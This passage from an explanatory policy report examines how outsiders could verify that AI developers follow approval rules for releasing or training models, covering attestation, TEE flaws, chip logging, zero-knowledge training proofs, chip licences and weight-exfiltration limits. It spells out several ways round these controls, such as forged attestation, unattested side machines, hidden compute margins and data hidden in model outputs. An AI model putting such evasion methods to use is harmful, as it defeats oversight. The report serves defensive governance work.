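Because these conditions are part of the measured code, a verifier can read them in advance and no executive can loosen them at the time of use. Before it decrypts anything, the program should also wait for a signed receipt for its alert from a director, a regulator or a public log. Otherwise the company could block the alert by disconnecting the machine from the network. Even with these safeguards, three officers who all report to the chief executive are a weak substitute for an outsider.

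The design provides the least assurance of continuity, because an attestation report normally describes the software as it was when the machine loaded it, and an attacker may be able to alter a program while it runs. Spina and colleagues wrote their framework mainly to address this. It checks the running operating system and programs every 60 seconds by default, and a failed check can cut off access to keys. Each result carries a higher serial number than the last, so the recipient can detect a replayed result.

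Copying two terabytes took 27 minutes in the earlier example, long enough for 27 of these checks. But a decryption key is only a few dozen bytes long, and cutting off access does not help once someone has taken it. The researchers also concede that the basic checks would miss some kinds of tampering with the operating system, as well as an attacker who imitated the program's normal behaviour. The framework is a specification open for comment, and a shared reference implementation is still to come.

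### What companies and researchers have built

Technology companies already use attestation to convince customers that their data is private. Gloria Z lists Apple, WhatsApp, Google and a smaller company, Tinfoil, as examples.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes the software for each release so that outside researchers can inspect it, and records the software's hash in a public log. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested software appears in the log can decrypt it. To spy on one user with altered software, Apple would have to publish that software or defeat the attestation.

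This is the closest large-scale example of what a verifier of approval rules would want, because ordinary phones do the checking automatically and Apple cannot choose who inspects the software. But Apple also designs the chips and issues their certificates, so users still have to trust that it made the chips honestly. The service also protects users' data, whereas an approval rule has to restrict what an AI developer does with its own model.

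Cohere, an AI developer that sells mainly to businesses, attests the software that runs its models for some customers. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes a customer-side program that checks the CPU and GPU before sending any data, and refuses to connect if the hashes do not match a signed public release. Cohere publishes the code in a form that outsiders can rebuild. Here too, the attestation reports cover how the service handles customers' data, but not who may copy or release the model.

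A developer could use the same method for the program that checks approvals, which would be much smaller than the software that runs a model. Anthropic's public descriptions of two-party control do not include an attestation report that outsiders could check. A board or regulator would have to ask each developer whether it has one and, if so, request a live challenge.

Researchers have also used attestation to check safety tests. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype for a developer and an auditor who do not trust each other. Both check the attestation report from a newly started TEE. The developer then sends the TEE the encrypted model, and the auditor sends it the encrypted test. The TEE runs the test and publishes the score in a public log, with a signed statement linking the score to the hashes of the model and the test. This keeps the weights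 hidden from the auditor and the questions hidden from the developer, who therefore cannot train the model to answer them.

When a customer later uses the model, another TEE loads it only if its hash matches the one in the log. Each answer comes with a signed record linking it to the tested model and its score.

The researchers tried this with a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, using Amazon's TEE. They compressed the model to save memory and ran 500 prompts from each of three tests, on general knowledge, summarising text and handling toxic messages. The table compares the TEE with two ordinary set-ups.

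| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Score on knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE on four CPU cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Four CPU cores without a TEE | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| GPU without a TEE, less compressed model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The TEE cost 2.2 times as much as the same number of ordinary CPU cores and about 48 times as much as the GPU. (Schnabl and colleagues' headline figure for the GPU comparison is 21.7 times, but that matches the CPU run without a TEE.) Generating 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the TEE and eight minutes on the GPU. Most of the difference comes from running the model on CPUs, which was necessary because this TEE could not include a GPU. The researchers expect a version with a suitable GPU to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary use.

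The prototype also tested a compressed model, which scored lower than the full model. The system can prove that a company derived one from the other, but not that the two behave alike. A customer who buys the full model would therefore be relying on a test of the compressed one.

This overhead matters less for approval rules than for safety tests. A CPU can check two signatures in a fraction of a second, so the gate program would work well even in a slow TEE. Most of the design's overhead comes from attesting every machine that later runs the model.

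### Code that outsiders cannot read

A hash identifies a program without revealing what it does. Asad and colleagues point out that a chip will correctly report the hash of a program with a secret backdoor, and the verifier will not detect the backdoor. If a company gives a regulator only the gate program's expected hash, the regulator can confirm that the program has not changed, but not that it requires two signatures.

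The company's best answer is to publish the gate program. It contains no trade secrets, and a short program is easier for outsiders to read in full. The surrounding software is harder to deal with. The gate program needs an operating system, and the machines that run the model need GPU drivers and the company's own model-serving code, which it may keep secret. Gloria Z recommends an operating system without remote login or other tools that could change the machine after it starts. This leaves less code to inspect and gives administrators fewer ways to interfere.

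If code must stay secret, an auditor could read it on the company's premises, build it there and publish the hash, but the public would then have to trust the auditor. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes using TEEs for part of that job. A published program in one TEE builds the secret code and signs a certificate containing the hashes of the code and the finished program. A second published program, also in a TEE, tests the same code and signs a certificate containing the code's hash and the test results. The verifier, who never sees the code, checks that both certificates give the same hash for it and that the finished program matches the one on the company's server.

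Imamura's prototype ran a standard scanner that looks for common security mistakes in Python programs. Such a scanner might easily miss a line that lets one particular person through with a single signature. The design also allows a stricter test, in which the TEE checks a mathematical proof that the program never decrypts the weights without two valid signatures. The company could keep the code and the proof secret as long as it published the exact statement being proved.

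A developer could also run many tests and give a regulator certificates only for the ones its code passed. Imamura therefore advises verifiers to specify the tests they require.

### Trust in the chip maker

Anyone who controls a chip maker's signing keys can produce a validly signed report about a program that no machine is running. Gloria Z considers this the hardest part of attestation to accept. A government could pressure the maker, or the maker could have a financial interest in the developer's success. Google designs many of the chips it uses to train and run its own models, so relying on a report from one of those chips would mean trusting the company being examined.

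Verifiers also differ in how many companies they have to trust. Spina and colleagues distinguish between checking the chip maker's certificates directly, relying on a cloud company to check them, and relying on the chip maker's own checking service. They want every attestation to disclose which of these it uses. Cohere's customers with AMD processors can check the CPU report themselves, but they rely on an Nvidia service to check the GPU report. A regulator investigating a developer that is also a cloud company should insist on checking the certificates directly.

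Even an honest chipmaker can ship products with security flaws. Asad and colleagues report that researchers used firmware flaws to extract the secret behind the signing keys of first-generation SEV-SNP chips and could then forge attestation reports. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes a different flaw, in some Zen 5 products, that a malicious administrator could use to interfere with a protected program. AMD has released or scheduled fixes.

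The verifier therefore has to follow security news and reject reports from machines with outdated firmware. This can conflict with keeping the model available. If a maker discloses a serious flaw on a Monday and the company needs until Friday to update its machines, the key service must either refuse them all for four days or accept reports that someone may have forged.

Open chip designs could eventually reduce the need for trust by letting outsiders inspect the circuits that produce the reports. Gloria Z mentions several such projects, including OpenTitan, and says companies have put some of the designs into commercial products. However, an open design does not prove that the factory followed it.

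### When the owner of the machine is the suspect

Researchers with physical access to a machine have also forged attestation reports. The Hacker News (2025) reported that a team had extracted keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, in some cases including the keys that fully updated machines use to sign reports. The team also showed it could use extracted keys to undermine Nvidia's protection for GPUs.

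Intel and AMD both responded that their products were not designed to stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as the platforms covered by the new research. Intel responded similarly to earlier attacks on SGX, an older Intel TEE. Intel (2025) advised people who rely on attestation to check how well the machines are physically protected, and noted that owners can show which machines they control.

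AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it does not plan a fix. It gave the same answer to an earlier finding in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. But AMD sometimes does more than it says it has to. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes from December 2025 for another flaw that requires physical access, and AMD describes those fixes as an additional layer of defence.

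The makers' position is reasonable for their usual customers. When a bank rents computers from a cloud company, the main danger is a dishonest administrator or a hacker, and the cloud company would lose a lot of business if its staff attacked customers' machines. Asad and colleagues describe the result: the customer distrusts the cloud company's software but trusts the company not to tamper physically with the chips.

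The person trying to get around an approval rule may be the chief executive of the company that owns the building where the machine is kept. A chief executive can give a technician weeks to work on the machine, or have someone alter it before it goes into service. Attestation is therefore strong evidence against tampering by an administrator at a keyboard, but much weaker evidence against tampering by the leadership. The leadership is the harder problem, since an administrator has a boss who can enforce the rule by ordinary means.

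A forger may need to break only one machine, because its signing key would let them pass off any program as the gate program and ask the key service for the decryption key. The service should therefore accept reports only from a fixed list of machines, not from every genuine chip.

Several researchers have suggested tying an attestation report to a place. In *Proof of Cloud* (2025), the verifier matches the chip's report with one signed by the cloud company, which shows that the machine is in a known data centre. In *TEE Anchor* (2026), an organisation endorses the machines it manages. Both schemes are useful against a stranger with a stolen or second-hand server, but they depend on the organisation being honest. If a developer endorses its own machines, the endorsement gives no protection against the developer's chief executive.

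Attestations are more useful if someone other than the developer owns the building that houses the machines, and Imamura recommends a neutral host when one of the parties has a motive to cheat. This is practical for an approval rule because the key service and the gate program need only a few machines, which an auditor or regulator could keep in a locked room that the developer's staff enter only with a witness. The thousands of machines that run the model, however, stay with the developer or its cloud partners. Someone with physical access might take the weights from one of them after a properly approved release, so a neutral host protects the approval decision better than it protects the weights.

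Inspectors could seal those other machines and check them later without warning. A broken seal shows that someone opened a machine, but by then the weights may have been taken. Large clusters also need constant repairs. If 1% of 5,000 servers needed opening each month, an inspector would have to witness 50 repairs a month. Inspecting machines before they go into service is easier. Apple says it takes detailed images of the components of its Private Cloud Compute servers before putting the servers into use, and that an observer from outside the company monitors the process.

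A verifier can also demand reports from more than one maker's chips. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking any one maker's TEE. If two machines with different chips must both confirm the approvals, and the risks are independent, the chance of a forged approval falls to 1%. But if each machine holds the whole decryption key, the chance that at least one leaks it rises to 19%. Schnabl and colleagues warn that in their audits, too, running a test on several makers' TEEs makes the result more trustworthy but the model less secure. Splitting the key between the machines, as in the threshold methods of the last section, avoids the added risk of a leak, because one broken TEE then reveals nothing about the key.

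However, the assumption of independence is doubtful. The 2025 research affected Intel and AMD at the same time, much as a single false display deceived all of Bybit's signers. Two makers are still better than one, but probably by much less than calculated.

### Routes around the attested machine

Attestation covers only the programs that a verifier challenges. Gloria Z points out that a machine's owner could start a second virtual machine next to the attested one, without any of the checks, and neither could detect the other. The second machine is no threat to the weights if every copy is encrypted and only the gate program can obtain the key. But it can be used to bypass the controls if the key service leaves any copy unprotected, such as an old backup or a snapshot on a researcher's server.

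The attested program can also leak the weights itself. A TEE stops other software from reading the program's memory, but it does not stop the program from sending data elsewhere. If the company's model-serving code includes a tool for exporting weights, perhaps for debugging, an engineer could use it without breaking any protection. The verifier has to check for such tools in every program that receives decrypted weights, including programs run at cloud partners.

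Encryption also cannot protect copies made before it began. An executive who kept an unencrypted snapshot from training can run the model without the key service. A developer that adopted this whole design tomorrow could not use it to prove that no earlier copy of its current models exists.

The developer could do better with its next model by training it on attested machines from the beginning and encrypting every snapshot. The entire training cluster would need protection, including the links between racks, and the verifier would have to begin checking before the run started. For models that already exist, the verifier has to search for stray copies and for the chips that could run them.

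## Accounting for every chip and every copy of the weights

AI chips are easier to find than copies of a model's weights. A large training run needs thousands of chips, a building to hold them and a lot of electricity, whereas the weights it produces can fit on a portable drive. Researchers who want to rule out undeclared work have therefore concentrated on the chips. Most had treaties between rival states in mind, but a regulator could use the same methods on a single company, probably more easily, because the company has to obey the law of the country where it operates.

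### Logging built into the chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes an early detailed design. It relies on each chip holding and updating part of the weights during training, since a large model does not fit on one chip. The chip's firmware pauses the chip at random moments, sends a copy of its part of the weights to the developer's own storage, and records the copy's hash where only the firmware can write. The timing has to be random because a developer who knew when the next copy was due could swap in harmless weights just before it.

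The developer also keeps a record of each training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. An inspector picks chips at random and reads the hashes of weight snapshots stored on them. For each hash, the developer must produce a training record that accounts for the snapshot. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the inspector repeats selected stretches on a cluster that both sides trust and checks that the results match the record closely enough.

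To check an approval rule, the inspector would also check whether enough approvers had signed for the run in the record. The inspector would detect an undeclared run if a snapshot matched no record, and a bypass of the rule if the matching record lacked signatures. A dishonest developer might try to invent a record that leads to the right weights. Shavit thought this was plausibly too hard to do but did not prove it, and Baker and colleagues later warned that a dishonest developer might be able to fake results it had never computed.

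Random inspection is good at detecting large secret runs. Suppose a company with 100,000 chips secretly uses 2,000 of them for 90 days, and each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average. Nearly all of the 2,000 will hold at least one incriminating snapshot, so an inspector who examines 150 chips at random has a 95% chance of finding one. Spreading the same work across more chips makes it easier to detect. If all 100,000 chips spend 2% of their time on the secret run, about one in six will hold an incriminating snapshot, and the inspector needs to examine only 17 chips for the same 95% chance.

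Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors, each examining 1,000 chips a year, could monitor the whole world for training runs of 10^25 operations or more. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. Shavit assumed ten million chips worldwide, and the number of inspections needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of chips. Nvidia alone shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023, according to a figure that Baker and colleagues cite, so the estimate is probably too low now.

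The developer owns the chips and can tamper with them, the same weakness that limits remote attestation. Shavit argues that most physical attacks leave damage that an inspector can see afterwards. Two other gaps are harder to close. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features. Chips used for AI training also do other work, such as climate modelling, and the firmware cannot reliably tell the two apart. Some chips would have to be exempt from logging, and the guarantee would cover only the rest.

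### Checks that do not depend on the chip

In 2025, Baker and colleagues described six layers of verification, the first of which is logging on the chip. Two more use devices outside the chips: network taps, which record the data passing between chips, and sensors, which measure things such as power use. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. A complete version of any layer could in principle detect violations by itself, so one broken layer would not ruin the whole system.

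They had good reasons not to rely on the chips alone. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's protected-computing technologies. Firmware updates can fix some flaws, but others are in the hardware and last as long as the chip does. Baker and colleagues put the cost of replacing four million chips at about $120 billion, or $30,000 each. At that price, a company with 100,000 chips would pay $3 billion to replace them.

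Engineers can attach taps and sensors to existing chips and keep these devices simple enough for both sides to inspect, but the verifier has to infer what a chip is doing from the outside. Recording all the traffic between chips would require new versions of the hardware that carries it, while a tap further from the chips would miss much of that traffic.

### Proofs of training

In principle, a developer could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it trained a model exactly as declared while keeping the model secret. Baker and colleagues cited an estimate that this would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000.

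*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a design with an expected overhead of only 2–10%. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the data, the starting weights and a description of the procedure. During training, it publishes hashes of intermediate results, while a separate tap, which the auditor trusts, hashes the traffic between machines. The auditor then picks a step at random. The developer repeats that step on its own chips and proves that a random selection of the resulting numbers follows from what it published.

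Proving a sample instead of the whole calculation reduces the overhead. If 1% of the numbers in a set of results are wrong, the chance that 4,605 random picks miss all of them is 0.99^4605, or about 10^-20. Most of the remaining overhead comes from making the chips repeat their arithmetic exactly.

This design would suit an approval rule. The approvers could sign the published hashes and a ceiling on total operations before the run began. Each proof includes a running total, so a run that exceeded the ceiling would fail its next proof.

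Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a proof of concept would take about 36 months, or until mid-2029 if work began at once. They list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest concerns backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust the weights. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of it for a model with even a million parameters, and a fundamental obstacle to doing so would force a redesign.

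The design also does not yet cover several methods that leading developers use: models that activate only some of their parts for each word, training by trial and reward, and runs spread over several data centres. Proofs for the most advanced models are therefore more than 36 months away. Even a perfect proof would cover only the declared run, so the company could still be training another model elsewhere without declaring it.

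### Matching the chips against the declared work

To find undeclared work on known chips, the verifier compares what the chips could have done with what the company says they did. Take a cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40% of that speed. Over 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, the cluster performs:

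100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations

If the company can account for 98% of this work, the unexplained 2% comes to about 6 × 10^24 operations. By Shavit's figures, that is about 20 times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 and more than twice what Google used for PaLM. Both models are far behind today's, and a cheat would probably do better to alter an existing model. According to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) typically takes less than 1% of the computing used in the original training. The missing 2% would be enough for at least two rounds of fine-tuning on a model that had taken the whole cluster 90 days to train. Someone could use it to remove the model's restrictions or give it a hidden loyalty.

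A 2% margin is also optimistic. In Baker and colleagues' simplest method, the verifier assumes that the chips ran about as efficiently as possible and calculates how many hours the declared work should have taken. Suppose the verifier thinks the chips can reach at most 40% of their peak speed, but the company's engineers have secretly reached 45%. The extra five percentage points amount to 3.9 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, about as many as Meta needed to train its Llama 3.1 405B model, and the accounts would still balance. If the verifier assumes 45% and an honest company manages only 40%, a ninth of the company's chip time will appear to have gone to undeclared work.

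The verifier could instead estimate the number of operations from the electricity the chips use. This is difficult because the energy per operation depends on the kind of arithmetic, the cooling and the age of the chip. When Meta trained Llama 3, the cluster's speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day. Variation of that size could hide much of the gap the verifier is looking for. A third method compares the rise and fall of power use with the pattern the declared work should produce, but a cheating developer might be able to imitate it.

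A gap in the accounts can therefore come from an error on either side. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier first ask for an explanation, then investigate more closely, and only later demand a pause or impose a partial penalty.

Running a copied model takes far less computing than any of these margins. Two terabytes of weights fit in the memory of 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each, such as Nvidia's H100, though running the model would require a few more chips for working space. Those 25 chips are 0.025% of the cluster, or one-eightieth of the unexplained 2%. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a trillion-parameter model would need about 2 × 10^20 operations to write 100 million tokens, or about 75 million words. That is less than a millionth of the cluster's work over the 90 days.

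Random inspection does not help much either. A sample of 150 chips has less than a 4% chance of including one of the 25. Even if it did, the snapshot might look legitimate, because the weights would match a properly approved training run. The inspector would also need a list of the machines each model was allowed to run on. And a thief could run the copy on chips outside the company's cluster.

### Chips that need a licence

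Hidden chips would matter less if they could not run large jobs without permission. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, called a guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the chip passes through this processor, which can encrypt the data and sign statements about the chip's work. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device wipes its secret keys. It could also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the chip.

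The guarantee processor could also block any job above a certain size unless the job had an unexpired licence. A licence would be a signed message that names the job, the chips and an end date. In a multi-party version, the processor would count the signatures and block the job if there were fewer than k. This would move the approval check from the developer's servers to every chip that could do the work. In one scheme Ansari describes, a chip with an expired licence slows to 1% of its normal performance.

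A developer could easily get around a size limit by splitting a large training run into small ones. Ansari cites a calculation that someone could have disguised the training of BLOOM, a 2022 language model, as 58 separate jobs. Guarantee processors would therefore have to exchange signed records and keep a common total for each model.

Whoever signs the licences controls the chips, and Petrie and colleagues leave open who that would be, from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. If the owner alone sets the rules, the chief executive can change them, and the licence provides little assurance beyond the company's own promise. A regulator with sole control could bind the chief executive, but could also shut down a company for political reasons. Requiring signatures from both the company and one of several outside bodies would prevent either side from starting a run alone, but the outside bodies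 could still block the company if they all refused.

Baker and colleagues describe a milder option, in which a few of the developer's own chips issue the licences and the verifier monitors every message to and from them. The company can start any run it likes, but not in secret. This would reveal a breach of an approval rule without giving an outsider the power to stop legitimate work. It would not make the rule bind, because the chief executive could still go ahead without the required approvals.

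Nobody has built a prototype of a multi-party licence. Ansari lists unanswered questions about who would keep the keys, who would choose the signatories, and what should happen when a signatory does not respond. One slow signatory can idle a cluster worth billions of dollars if silence counts as refusal, but if silence counts as consent, someone can cheat by stopping the request from reaching a signatory.

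### Why nobody can prove that a copy does not exist

A copy of a model's weights is hard to find because the drive holding it can sit in a safe, using no electricity and sending no messages. An inspector could search every building the company owns and miss a drive in an employee's home. Shavit acknowledges that weights can be copied undetectably and treats the spread of finished models as a separate problem.

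Evidence can still lower the estimated probability that a secret copy exists. Suppose a regulator starts with a 10% suspicion that there is one and carries out three checks, each with a 50% chance of finding it. If all three find nothing and their errors are independent, the probability falls to about 1.4%. If any copy that escapes one check escapes them all, it falls only to 5.3%. A regulator should therefore choose checks that fail for different reasons. Adding more such checks lowers the probability further, but never to zero.

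**Limits on outgoing data.** Anthropic already limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. A model's ordinary work produces little data. A cluster that sends customers a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, needs only four megabytes a second. If its connection allowed no more than that, sending out two terabytes of weights would take almost six days and require stopping all customer traffic. A thief who hid the weights in 1% of the traffic would need about 19 months, though the limit wouldn't stop someone from carrying them out on a drive.

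The verifier can also test whether the data leaving the cluster came from declared work. It takes a random sample of answers, reruns the declared model on the same questions, and compares the results. Suppose a thief hides 100 bytes of the weights in each answer. Stealing two terabytes would take 20 billion answers, and rechecking just one in a million would find about 20,000 altered ones. The test depends on the model giving the same answer each time. If the verifier has to tolerate small differences, a thief can hide data in them, though more slowly.

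**Encrypting the weights.** Guarantee processors could extend the encryption used with attested machines to every chip, so that a stolen file would be useless without an approved chip. This is the most promising protection against copying because nobody has to find the copy. It is still a design, and it also would not protect copies made before the weights were encrypted.

Inspectors can check a data centre for hidden rooms, unmetered power cables and undeclared generators. Nuclear inspectors compare buildings with their declared designs, sometimes during construction, and AI inspectors could do the same. If a developer does not want inspectors in its data centre, it can remove the storage drives and send the chips chosen for inspection to a neutral site, as Shavit suggests. Site inspections are good at finding large equipment but will rarely find a storage drive.

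**Registering the chips.** A register would record each advanced chip's serial number and owner from manufacture to destruction. An inspector could then ask to see a random sample. If all 300 chips sampled from a cluster of 100,000 are present, the inspector can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are missing. But 1% of the cluster is 1,000 chips, enough to run 40 copies of the two-terabyte model.

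Between inspections, trusted computers at known places could check the chips' locations by timing their replies. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a chip's reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the request, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. This could reveal that a chip had left the country, but not that it had moved to the building next door. It also can't show what the chip is doing.

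**Interviewing the staff.** A training run is hard to keep secret because so many people have to help. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 credits 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft's staff. If 100 people knew about a secret run and each independently had a 2% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one would reveal it would be 87%. If only two people knew about a secret copy of the weights, the chance would be 4%.

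Baker and colleagues suggest that the company regularly send employees to an office the verifier controls, so that nobody stands out by going. There, an employee could compare the company's declarations with what they know from their own work. Someone who has never heard of a secret cluster may still notice that the declared number of chips is wrong. The researchers warn that these methods will weaken as AI takes over more of the work, since a secret project will then need fewer people.

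### Which methods exist

Ansari rates 20 ways of governing AI through hardware, from those a government could use today to those that exist only as ideas. The table combines these ratings with estimates from the other papers.

| Method | Status | Time needed | Cost or limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site inspections | Exist | Available now | Labour-intensive; no cover between visits |
| Staff interviews and whistleblower programmes | Exist in other fields | Short | Relatively cheap; weak against small groups |
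| Power meters and cloud billing records | Exist | Available now | Too coarse to find small jobs |
| Chip register | Needs engineering, not new science | Near term | Misses older chips unless someone traces them |
| Location checks by timing | Needs engineering, not new science | Near term | Under $1 million over several years |
| Taps and sensors for compute accounting | Design | No firm estimate | Up to one device per chip |
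| Counting operations on the chip | Design | 18 months to 4 years, then 4 years to spread | May require new chips |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of training | Design | About 36 months to a proof of concept | 2–10% of the cost of training |
| Guarantee processors | Design | Several years | Early versions may be less secure |
| Multi-party licences | Design, with no prototype | No estimate | Needs agreement on who signs |

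The methods available now can find a hidden building or a large group of missing chips, but not a small job on a declared cluster. The papers roughly agree on how long stronger methods will take. The figures Ansari cites for counting operations on the chip total five and a half to eight years. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues allow six to ten years for custom verification chips, so they try to do without them. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that outsiders could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could do so after five years of serious effort. On any of these estimates, a full system is unlikely before 2030.

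The papers disagree more about how ready the simpler tools are. Ansari rates software that recognises AI training from a cluster's activity as usable now if the operator cooperates, and cites 95% accuracy in tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Baker and colleagues treat it only as a supplement, because they think it gives too little detail to verify rules on particular kinds of training or use. Their caution is more appropriate for an approval rule, since an unapproved training run can look just like an approved one.

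### Objections to watching the chips

A system that can find secret training runs could also expose what ordinary customers do with their computers. Ansari lists threats to personal privacy and trade secrets, and warns that oppressive governments could misuse a chip register. The designers reply that they would monitor only large numbers of data-centre chips, not personal computers, and would reveal as little as possible. A guarantee processor could confirm that training a model took fewer than a certain number of operations without revealing the exact number. This answers much of the objection, but a regulator that receives only these confirmations has to trust the system that produces them. Ansari concludes that perfect privacy and perfect verification are incompatible.

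Monitoring equipment could also give attackers new ways into a company. A network tap inside an AI data centre would be very useful to a spy. Baker and colleagues propose letting both sides examine the design, taking apart a random sample of the devices and keeping them off the internet. The developer would also control how much data left each device. Those precautions are easier to apply to a simple tap than to a guarantee processor, which runs complicated software and handles unencrypted weights.

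The most serious objection is to the off-switch. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a guarantee processor could stop its chip unless it installed an update at set intervals, perhaps every three months. Whoever signs the updates could then shut down the chips by withholding one, so an approval rule meant to restrain one company's chief executive could give someone else control over the whole industry. Ansari expects many countries to reject a system that gives a few chip-producing states, mainly the United States, this power over them.

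Petrie and colleagues would reduce the danger by requiring several major states to approve every rule. They also offer a version that only verifies and cannot stop anything, which they say would give states no new power to coerce. The second version is better for confirming that a company follows its approval rule, because it would let a regulator detect an unapproved run and use ordinary legal penalties, and a mistake by the regulator would not shut down a cluster.

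Chip makers have commercial reasons to resist these measures. A hardware security expert told Baker and colleagues that it is "very difficult" to convince these companies that security may have to reduce performance. Extra checks can delay a new product, and foreign customers may avoid chips that another government can switch off. Petrie and colleagues reply that customers already want chips that protect their models and data, and that governments could require similar features in the chips they buy. External taps and sensors would need less help from the makers, though the most thorough taps would still require changes to the hardware around the chips.

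Governments can pressure chip makers partly because few companies can manufacture the most advanced chips. Ansari warns that this may change as China builds up its own industry, possibly before the last of these designs are ready.
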